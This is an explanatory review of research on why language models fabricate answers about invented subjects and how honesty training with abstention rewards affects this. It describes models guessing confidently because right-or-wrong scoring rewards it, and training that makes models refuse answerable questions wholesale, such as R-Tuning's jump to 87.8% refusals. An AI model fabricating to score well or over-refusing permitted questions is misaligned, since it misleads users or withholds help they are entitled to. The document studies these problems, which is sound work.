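The result also held in two larger models. The correlation was 0.90 for Mistral Small 3, with 24 billion parameters, and 0.58 for Mistral Large, with 123 billion. Mistral Large still answered 68% of the questions, so size did not prevent fabrication. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.5%, compared with 20.5% for the assistant version. The correlation for the base version was 0.81, so the pattern does not depend on assistant training.

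The prompt also had a large effect on fabrication. Removing the instruction to answer with a single short phrase lowered the fabrication rate to 37.8% in Gemma, 26.7% in Mistral 7B and 0.1% in Llama. Linearity still predicted fabrication in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, but Llama fabricated too rarely for a meaningful correlation.

When Lu and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, Mistral's fabrication rate fell to 3.9% and the others' to zero or nearly zero. High linearity therefore predicts where a model will fabricate when the prompt favors answering, but it does not make fabrication inevitable. The comparison used only invented subjects, so it does not show how many known facts the instruction caused the models to withhold.

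### How the same structure could help recall and hide ignorance

When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on more linear relations. Lu and colleagues speculate that a model can learn a linear relation's facts from fewer mentions because those facts share a structure. Models therefore tend to fabricate most often about invented subjects on the same relations where they are most accurate about real ones.

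An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose we ask a model 100 questions about which constellation a star is in and 100 about who a company's chief executive is, and 20 questions in each set are about subjects the model has never encountered.

| | Constellation | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Known subjects: right | 72 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Known subjects: wrong | 8 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Known subjects: declined | 0 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
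| Unknown subjects: fabricated | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 73% | 74% |

In this made-up example, answers about the two relations are equally reliable overall. But the model fabricates an answer for 18 of the 20 unknown stars and only 4 of the 20 unknown companies.

Wrong answers on linear relations may also be harder to notice. Lu and colleagues examined 13,960 answers about real subjects that did not match the stored object, and judged that 80.9% of them were a plausible kind of answer, such as a real but wrong country. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

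Part of that correlation comes from the definition of "plausible", which required the answer to exist. Models rarely invent a country but often invent a person, so the definition lowers the scores of relations whose answers are people, and these are often the least linear. For example, "Salomon Menuhin" did not count as a plausible father for Yehudi Menuhin, though most readers would find the name believable. The 80.9% figure therefore probably understates how many of the wrong answers could mislead someone.

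### Is answer concentration the better explanation?

When a relation has a few common answers, its answers are easy to guess, and the relation may also be easier to fit with an affine map. The concentration of answers, rather than linearity, could therefore cause the high fabrication rates.

Lu and colleagues tested this by predicting fabrication rates from measures of concentration, then checking whether adding linearity improved the prediction. They used 60 data points, one for each combination of model and relation, and allowed each model its own average rate. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link with linearity at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

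| Measure of concentration | Variation explained without linearity | With linearity | p-value for linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | 51.6% | 64.6% | below 0.001 |
| Normalized entropy | 51.6% | 64.6% | below 0.001 |
| Number of different objects | 58.3% | 64.6% | 0.022 |
| Effective number of answers | 61.4% | 64.6% | 0.088 |
| Top share and normalized entropy | 51.6% | 64.0% | below 0.001 |
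| Number of different objects and normalized entropy | 59.2% | 64.0% | 0.032 |

Linearity lost significance when the comparison included the effective number of answers, which alone explained nearly as much variation as the two measures together. Lu and colleagues call top share plus normalized entropy their strongest pair of controls, but that pair explained no more than either measure did alone. Linearity stayed significant most easily when the controls explained the least variation.

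However, the estimated effect of linearity hardly changed. Depending on the control, a relation whose linearity was 0.1 higher had a fabrication rate 14 to 15 points higher. Controlling for the effective number of answers made this estimate less certain but not much smaller. The two measures overlap too much to separate their effects with only 15 relations.

The p-values are probably too low as well, because the calculation for concentration did not account for the four models sharing the same relations and so treated the 60 points as more independent than they are. The controls for how real the invented names looked did account for this. With the same correction, linearity might also lose significance when the number of different objects is controlled for.

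A better test would use relations for which the two explanations make different predictions. Capitals are a good candidate because the relation is highly linear but every country has a different capital. If linearity matters more, models should often name a capital for an invented country such as "Velmora". If concentration matters more, they should usually decline to answer, because no capital is a good default guess. SyntHal has no such relation. Lu and colleagues required at least 41 usable facts per relation, and the collection has capitals for only 24 countries. The test would also need carefully chosen country names, since a model could form an answer from the name itself, such as "Velmora City".

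### Why 15 relations cannot establish a mechanism

Other properties of relations could also explain the correlation. For example, five of SyntHal's relations have people or characters as answers: a company's chief executive, a person's father and mother, and a superhero's archenemy and secret identity. If models often decline to name individuals, perhaps because their training discourages giving out personal details, that alone could produce much of the correlation. Testing for the correlation separately within these five relations and within the other ten would help to rule this out, but each group contains very few relations.

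Another possible explanation is how common the answer words are. In OLMo 3 7B, whose training data is public, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness correlated at 0.57 with how often a relation's objects appeared in that data. Frequent words may be easier to fit with a linear map and also easier for the model to produce as guesses.

Linearity is also related to cardinality. An affine map gives one output per subject, so, like TransE, it fits poorly when a subject has several objects. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports larger errors for encyclopedic facts than for grammatical relations, especially when the relation is one-to-many or many-to-many. By contrast, Rohweder and colleagues found that relations with very few possible answers were more faithful than expected. Faithfulness was 24 points above their prediction for a landmark's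 continent, which averages 189 subjects per object, and 38 points below it for a person's father.

Some faithfulness scores are misleading because they compare only the first piece of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model which university each of 91 people had attended, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. For those 54, the map could match the first piece of the model's answer without identifying a university.

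Rohweder and colleagues also question what linearity measures. They gave models the neutral prompt "X is known for" and used each subject's hidden state to calculate how highly the model's answer for a relation ranked. This ranking used no information about the relation, but it correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A relation therefore seems to be linear largely because its answer is among the things the model associates most strongly with the subject. For example, landmarks are known for the country they are in more often than people are known for who their father is.

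This poses a difficulty for Lu and colleagues' hypothesis, because an invented subject has no such associations. Tedoso Hall lacks whatever makes a real landmark's country easy to read from its hidden state, apart from any clues in the name.

The map's offset might fill that gap. When Rohweder and colleagues removed the part of the map that depends on the subject, the offset alone gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right playing position for 7, but it gave no correct capitals for 22 countries. For relations with few answers, the offset may be enough to produce a sensible default. If so, the number of possible answers may matter more than linearity for invented subjects. Neither team has tested the offset on invented subjects.

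### Why open-ended questions can also invite fabrication

The SyntHal result seems to conflict with PhantomBench, where Jung and Gonen found more fabrication about a concept's meaning than about its date or place. Questions about meaning may lead to more fabrication because they have a wider range of plausible answers, but SyntHal links less fabrication to relations such as a chief executive's name, which also have a huge range of possible answers.

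Both findings could be correct if fabrication depends on how easily the model can reach an acceptable answer. The model can make up a definition of "entermolecule chemistry" by writing a sensible sentence about molecules, and the name suggests most of that sentence. To make up a chief executive, it has to pick a specific name, and nothing in the question favors one over another.

The first few words of a reply could also produce both results. Suppose a refusal begins with "I", the model gives "I" a probability of 0.2, and the model always picks the most probable next word.

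- For a landmark's country, "United" has a probability of 0.3, so the model answers.
- For a chief executive, the probability is spread over hundreds of first names and none exceeds 0.02, so the model refuses.
- For a definition, "The" has a probability of 0.5 because it can begin many different definitions, so the model starts to answer before it needs any specific content.

These numbers are invented, but anyone with access to a model's probabilities can test the idea. For each relation, they would compare the probability that the model starts a refusal with the probability of its most likely opening for an answer. If the difference predicts fabrication better than linearity does, the number and spread of possible openings would be the simpler explanation.

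The two benchmarks also have different instructions, with SyntHal requiring a short phrase and PhantomBench allowing replies of any length. PhantomBench has several questions about the same concepts, while many SyntHal relations need different kinds of subject from one another. A fair comparison would use the same instructions and the same invented companies to test requests for a country, a founder and a one-sentence description.

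### Features that signal a familiar entity

A model can also avoid fabrication if its hidden states signal that the subject itself is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features chosen from thousands.

They first sorted films, songs, cities and basketball players by whether Gemma 2 2B knew them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active mainly on known entities of all four types, and another mainly on unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version refuse almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, strengthening the "known" feature led the model to give a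 date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible link between the "unknown" feature and recall. Some attention heads, the components that copy information between positions in the text, normally extract facts from an entity's name. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal. Features that promote refusal are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model did not know the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers asked which sport he plays, features related to sports pushed the model toward naming one, but the refusal features had a stronger effect. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer"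 features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can also fail without interference. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active because the name was familiar, even though the model lacked the answer.

If refusals depended only on the subject's familiarity, a model would refuse to name an invented person's occupation as often as their father. The subject's familiarity and the relation's linearity could both affect refusals by competing, as in the Batkin example. An unfamiliar name would push the model toward refusing, while a linear relation would push it toward answering by supplying a strong candidate. Lu and colleagues cite both studies but did not measure these features, so this link remains a proposal.

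The evidence for the features is also weaker than the demonstrations suggest. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and confirmed that strengthening the "unknown" feature greatly increases abstention. But the effect appeared only when they pushed the feature beyond the values it takes on ordinary text. Copying its normal value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one reproduced only a small part of the difference in abstention. Lindsey and colleagues likewise needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity.

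A feature that can control refusals is therefore not necessarily the one that normally does, and several features may contribute. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) changed a broader measure of familiarity in Gemma 4 12B and could raise refusals on well-known entities to 100% or lower them on unknown ones to zero. It also identified a separate direction in a later layer that suppressed refusals without changing familiarity, so a model may represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer.

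### An experiment that could test causation

Lu and colleagues fitted their maps on real subjects and never applied them to the invented ones. A researcher could first do this without intervening on the model, by applying the country map to Tedoso Hall and checking whether it gives "United States", as the model did. If the map predicted the models' fabricated answers no better than always choosing the most common one, it would be hard to argue that fabrications come from the map.

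The next step would be to change how readily an answer is available and count refusals. The experiment could use invented people and the relation "occupation":

1. Ask about 200 invented people and 200 real people whose occupations the model knows, using an instruction under which it sometimes refuses.
2. Find the part of a person's hidden state that most affects the output of the occupation map.
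3. Copy that part from a real person, such as a chemist, into the hidden state of an invented one. The copied values come from an ordinary question, so they stay within their normal range.
4. Ask the question again, and record both whether the model answers and what it says.
5. Repeat with an equally large change in random directions, to check that disturbing the hidden state is not enough to produce the effect.

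Che and Li's measure suits this design. It is the change caused by copying, divided by the natural difference between the two groups. Suppose the model answers for 95% of the real people and 60% of the invented ones, a difference of 35 percentage points. If copying raises the rate for invented people to 81%, it accounts for 21 ÷ 35 = 60% of the difference. If the random change raises the rate only to 62%, it accounts for about 6%.

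The content of the replies matters as much as the refusal rate. If the model starts answering "chemist" but refuses as often as before, the map affects which answer it gives but not whether it answers. If it refuses less often, having an answer available makes it more likely to respond. The researcher would also have to confirm that the familiarity features had not changed, since copying from a famous chemist could make the invented person seem familiar.

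In the reverse test, removal, the researcher would take invented people for whom the model named an occupation and replace the same part of the model's hidden states with values from invented people for whom it refused to name one. If the model then refused more often, that would suggest its fabrications normally depend on that part.

A clear result for occupation would show only that an available answer encourages fabrication for that one relation. To show that linearity explains the differences between relations, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment on many of them. If it does, the effect should be larger for more linear relations, even among relations with a similar number of possible answers.

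## Choosing what honesty training should target

Honesty training here means teaching a model to answer when it knows a fact and abstain when it does not. If models fabricate mostly on relations with a few common answers, such as a landmark's country, developers could concentrate the training on those relations. This might or might not work better than training on every kind of fact, depending on why models guess and how well the training generalizes to other relations.

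### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers often improve chatbots with reinforcement learning. The model replies to training questions, a program scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Saying "I don't know" then always earns 0, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that it is never the best choice. They found the same incentive in the benchmarks that companies use to compare models. Of ten popular ones, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

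This incentive should be stronger for some relations than for others. The argument for this is derived from made-up numbers, not measured. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the subjects of its questions. If it always answers "United States" when asked which country a landmark is in, it is right 30% of the time. If it makes up a name when asked for a company's chief executive, it is right 0.1% of the time. A guess therefore earns an average of 0.3 points for a landmark and 0.001 for a company.

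A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), could widen the gap. It collects a group of replies to the same question and compares each with the others:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KARL* that this happens whenever a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, because both get a reward of 0.

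Suppose a group has 16 replies to the same question, of which eight are guesses and eight are refusals. "United States" is right on 30% of the landmark questions, and each of those questions makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to refuse. The other 70% have no effect, so nothing pushes the model back toward refusing. For chief executives, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a lucky guess, even if all eight names were different. Training would therefore reinforce guessing about 40 times as often for landmarks as for chief executives.

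However, a model could learn to guess about landmarks and then guess about everything else. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with right-or-wrong rewards on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, its abstention rate fell to 0% on all four of their factual tests, including one on biomedicine. They did not report results by relation, but a model that never abstains will fabricate on every relation.

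### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only above the stated confidence. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues' text gives 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. The table applies the rule to the same made-up relations.

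| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong | Expected score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed country of an unfamiliar landmark | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 |
| Made-up chief executive of an unfamiliar company | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 − 0.999 × 3 ≈ −3.00 |
| Fact the model has probably learned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 |

Refusing is now better than guessing for both relations, but answering is still better than refusing for the learned fact. This result is also derived, and it assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

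The penalty does not discourage guessing when one answer is common enough. If 80% of unfamiliar landmarks were in the United States, guessing the United States would earn 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average, so training would reward the model for giving that answer whenever it did not recognize a landmark. Its confidence would be justified on the training questions, but it would still fabricate a country for Tedoso Hall.

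Adding invented subjects to the training questions can remove the incentive to guess. If half of the unfamiliar landmarks are invented and the model can't tell which, the same guess is right only 40% of the time. Guessing then loses 1.4 points on average, and refusing becomes the better choice. So for concentrated relations, the mix of training questions matters as well as the size of the penalty.

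### Teaching refusal by example

Earlier methods used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, first tests which training questions the model can answer. It then trains the model to give the stored answers to those questions and to admit uncertainty on the rest.

In one version of this method, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 256 replies to each question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. With so many attempts, lucky guesses can make a model seem to know a fact. If it gave 256 different names, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, one of them would be right on about 26% of questions. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to answer those questions.

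R-Tuning can also make a model refuse far too often. Gao and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, then tested the model on multiple-choice science questions. Refusals rose from 0.3% to 87.8%, and correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. The model had learned to refuse in general rather than to recognize questions it could not answer.

Fine-tuning can increase fabrication if the examples contain facts that the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on questions made from Wikidata triples and varied the share of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on facts it had previously known, including facts about relations that were not in the training set.

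Training a model to answer questions about subjects it does not know may teach it to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. Training on one relation can also increase errors on another. A training set should therefore pair unfamiliar subjects with refusals, even when the researcher knows the right answer.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, so researchers can reward a refusal without writing an example of one. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering earns more than refusing on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. They compared this three-way reward with other methods on four sets of factual questions. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to outside documents. The last two columns are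 calculated from the first two.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and the three-way reward produced similar numbers of refusals, but only the three-way reward made the remaining answers more reliable. R-Tuning reduced right and wrong answers in about the same proportion, as if the model had declined questions at random. R-Tuning did better with Qwen2.5 7B, raising accuracy on the questions the model answered from 27% to 46%, but the three-way reward raised it to 59%.

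The questions in these tests have answers, so the wrong replies include misremembered facts as well as fabrications. The results also do not show how the methods affect different relations.

A fixed three-way reward can also teach a model to refuse too much. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. In these groups, refusals always earn more reward than wrong answers, so the model quickly learns to refuse, sometimes on every question. If all replies are refusals, every reply earns the same reward and learning stops.

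The KARL method changes the reward according to whether the group contains a right answer. If it does, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or refusal scores −1. If it does not, a refusal scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. In its first stage, KARL also uses right-or-wrong rewards on part of the data to keep the model from refusing too early.

On NaturalQuestions, KARL reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised its right answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. The fixed three-way reward reduced wrong answers further, to 11.5%, but right answers fell to 34.9%.

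KARL may still encourage guessing on highly concentrated relations, because it treats a lucky guess as evidence of knowledge. Suppose "United States" is the right answer for 70% of unfamiliar landmarks. Guessing it earns 1 point and refusing loses 1 when it is right, and the scores are reversed when it is wrong. Guessing therefore earns 0.4 points on average, while refusing loses 0.4. Nobody has tested this derivation either.

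Other designs set the reward for refusing differently. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for models that search for information. The method gives a smaller reward for refusing when the model's estimated chance of answering correctly is higher, and also lowers the reward when training starts to produce too many refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

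### Why the penalty may not work as intended

The t/(1 − t) penalty gives a rational test-taker the right incentive, but training can distort that incentive. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with many thresholds, each stated in the prompt. The model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero.

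He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the way GRPO calculates advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the penalty whenever the group contains only two different rewards. In a group with 15 refusals and one wrong answer, for example, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −3.87 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9.

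A single right answer among 15 refusals gets an advantage of +3.87, and a single wrong answer gets −3.87, so a guess has a positive expected advantage whenever it is right more than half the time. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proved that once answers become this rare, the effective threshold is 50% whatever the intended threshold, t. If the most common answer to a relation is right for 60% of unfamiliar subjects, training could therefore encourage guessing even with t set to 0.75.

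He et al. removed the division by the standard deviation. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, the reward for a right answer fell from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong one from 9 to 0.9. The ratio between them stayed the same, so answering still had a positive expected reward only above 90% confidence.

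With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests in mathematics, science and factual knowledge increased from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. Accuracy at the 90% threshold was still about 9 points below the requested level.

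The method worked much less well on factual recall than on mathematics. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model met every threshold. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 38 points on average, compared with 45 for a model whose answers were all wrong. When forced to answer, the 4-billion-parameter model got fewer than 5% of these questions right, so it had few correct answers to separate from its errors. Progress in teaching a model to abstain on mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of progress on fabricated facts.

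Penalties can also make a model refuse everything, as Che and colleagues show. If p is the probability that the model answers, the force with which training changes that probability is proportional to:

p × (1 − p)

This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Training therefore does little to make a model that almost always refuses start answering again. Many training methods include a term that keeps the model close to its original version, but the same factor weakens that term too.

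The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and a change made for one question also affects others. In an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, refusals spread within ten training steps to questions the model could still solve.

Che and colleagues recommend making the model always answer and report its confidence. The software around the model can then replace any answer below a chosen threshold with a refusal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models in this way by adding a confidence score to the reward for a right answer. With c as the reported confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

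y − (c − y)²

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence c equals the true chance of being right. For a guess that is right 30% of the time, reporting 30% earns 0.09 points on average, while reporting 95% loses 0.33. The model can practice estimating its confidence on every question because it never refuses during training.

This approach can also target relations without extra training. A developer could require 75% confidence for most answers but 90% for a landmark's country. That would fit a suggestion by Lu and colleagues, who propose stricter checks of the evidence before a model answers on highly linear relations but did not test the idea. A higher threshold would help only if the model reported lower confidence for invented landmarks than for those it had learned about.

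### Training by relation

No published study appears to have selected honesty-training data by type of relation. R-Tuning and KARL base what they teach on whether the model can answer each question. He et al. drew training questions at random from one mathematics dataset and one factual dataset.

The closest evidence comes from *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models* (Albert-Roulhac, 2026), a thesis on ReWiSe, the winner of the 2025 LM-KBC competition. Albert-Roulhac tested whether light training could teach Qwen3-8B how to answer questions about particular relations. The method, called Relation Tuning, adds ten trainable vectors, containing 40,960 numbers in total, to the start of each prompt and leaves the model's own parameters, about 8 billion, unchanged.

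The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for models that reasoned before answering. ReWiSe used five examples in the prompt. Albert-Roulhac tested the trained version both with no examples and with five. Every version combined 20 replies to each question.

| Relation | ReWiSe, five examples | Trained, no examples | Trained, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | 59.7 | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Land borders | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
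| Area | 26.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 |
| Stadium capacity | 8.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| City of death | 43.0 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| Award winners | 7.3 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Overall | 41.7 | 29.4 | 41.3 |

With five examples, training lowered the score for stock exchanges by almost 9 points and raised the other scores by 3 points or less. The small gains could be due to chance. The scores may also be slightly too high because they come from the validation set that Albert-Roulhac used to choose how to combine the replies.

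In a follow-up test on 27 relations, Relation Tuning scored 30.6 overall with reasoning, compared with 35.7 for ReWiSe. Albert-Roulhac suggests that examples in the prompt did better because ReWiSe drew different ones for each reply, which made the 20 replies more varied.

These results show that the same training can help one relation and hurt another, but F1 does not separate fabrications from omissions. All the relations also shared the same trained vectors, so the experiment did not compare training on one kind of relation with training on another.

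One training example correctly says that the Dutch writer Jeroen Brouwers died in Maastricht, but its reasoning describes him as a civil servant who was reportedly shot. Another model had generated the reasoning, and the filter checked only the final answer. Training on such examples could teach a model to make up supporting details, so developers should either check the reasoning in an honesty-training set or leave it out.

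### How to test a targeted approach

A direct test would train copies of the same model on different relations and compare them on relations that none of them had seen in training. It could use 60 relations and proceed as follows:

1. Rank the relations by answer concentration, using the objects stored in a knowledge graph. Record linearity and the untrained model's fabrication rate as well, to compare which ranking works best.
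2. Set aside 20 whole relations from across the ranking. Testing on new subjects from a trained relation would not show whether the training carries over to other relations.
3. For each of the other 40 relations, collect equal numbers of subjects that the model knows and invented subjects, and ask about both in the same words. If all the landmarks were invented, the model could learn to refuse every question about countries.
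4. Train one copy on the 20 most concentrated relations, another on the 20 least concentrated, and a third on 20 chosen at random. Each copy should get the same number of examples.
5. Test each copy on the relations set aside. Measure how often it fabricates an answer for an invented subject and how often it withholds an answer that the original model knew.

The known subjects need varied answers. If nearly all the known landmarks were in the United States, a model could score well by answering "United States" for any familiar name. Including known landmarks in Slovenia or Peru would require it to recall the right country.

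The invented names in the test should come from a different source than those in training. Otherwise the model might learn to spot how a program combines name parts. A smaller set of rare real subjects would show whether the results apply beyond invented ones.

An equal mix of known and invented subjects also increases the risk of the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. A model that answered everything would be right at most half the time, so with t = 0.75 it would lose points on average. Researchers should therefore track how often the model withholds answers from the first training steps, or train it to report its confidence instead of refusing.

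The following made-up results show how to compare the copies.

| Training relations | Fabrication on concentrated relations | Fabrication on spread-out relations | Known answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 4% |
| Most concentrated | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Least concentrated | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Random | 25% | 10% | 8% |

The best choice of relations for honesty training depends on what users ask as well as on where the model fabricates most. The copy trained on concentrated relations does best where fabrication was originally highest. But if only half of users' questions about unfamiliar subjects concern concentrated relations, this copy fabricates on 20% of the questions, compared with 17.5% for the copy trained on random relations. If three quarters do, it fabricates on 17.5%, compared with 21.25% for the random copy.

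Researchers should repeat the whole experiment with several random starting points and different sets of held-out relations. A difference of a few points in one run could come from the choice of held-out relations.

### The case for training on every relation

Targeted training has a clear disadvantage if it changes behavior only in situations similar to its examples. Anthropic has found this problem in other alignment training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases that closely resembled a test of misbehavior. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits.

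Broader training worked better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the two tasks were very different. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By analogy, a model trained to abstain on questions about countries might learn a rule that applies only to countries and still make up birthplaces. Training on many relations would make such a narrow rule less useful.

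These findings concern conduct and character, and abstaining on factual questions may generalize differently. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to report its confidence on mathematics problems, then tested it on factual questions without further training. Its confidence matched its accuracy about as closely as it does in much larger models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

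Gao and colleagues also found that abstention carried over between subjects. They trained KARL only on NaturalQuestions, but wrong answers to biomedical questions fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while right answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. This further weakens the case for targeting particular relations, because choosing them adds little if a model can learn to recognize what it does not know from any reasonable mix of questions.

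Targeting particular relations is most useful when training carries over to similar relations but not to all of them. It could also help if concentrated relations made better training examples because models are especially prone to guess on them. Neither possibility has been tested, so a varied set of relations is the safer default. Developers could still add extra questions about concentrated relations, as long as they kept the others.

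Leading models differ so much in how often they guess that some developers may gain more from general training first. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures, from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

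These rates exclude questions the model answered correctly, so they do not show how many known answers each model withholds. They also combine all relations and do not show what caused the differences. Instructions may account for some of these, since telling a model to admit ignorance nearly eliminated fabrication on SyntHal.

If a model guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer, its developer could start with clearer instructions and abstention training on all kinds of relation. The developer could then measure fabrication for each relation to see whether the remaining errors are concentrated enough to justify targeted training.
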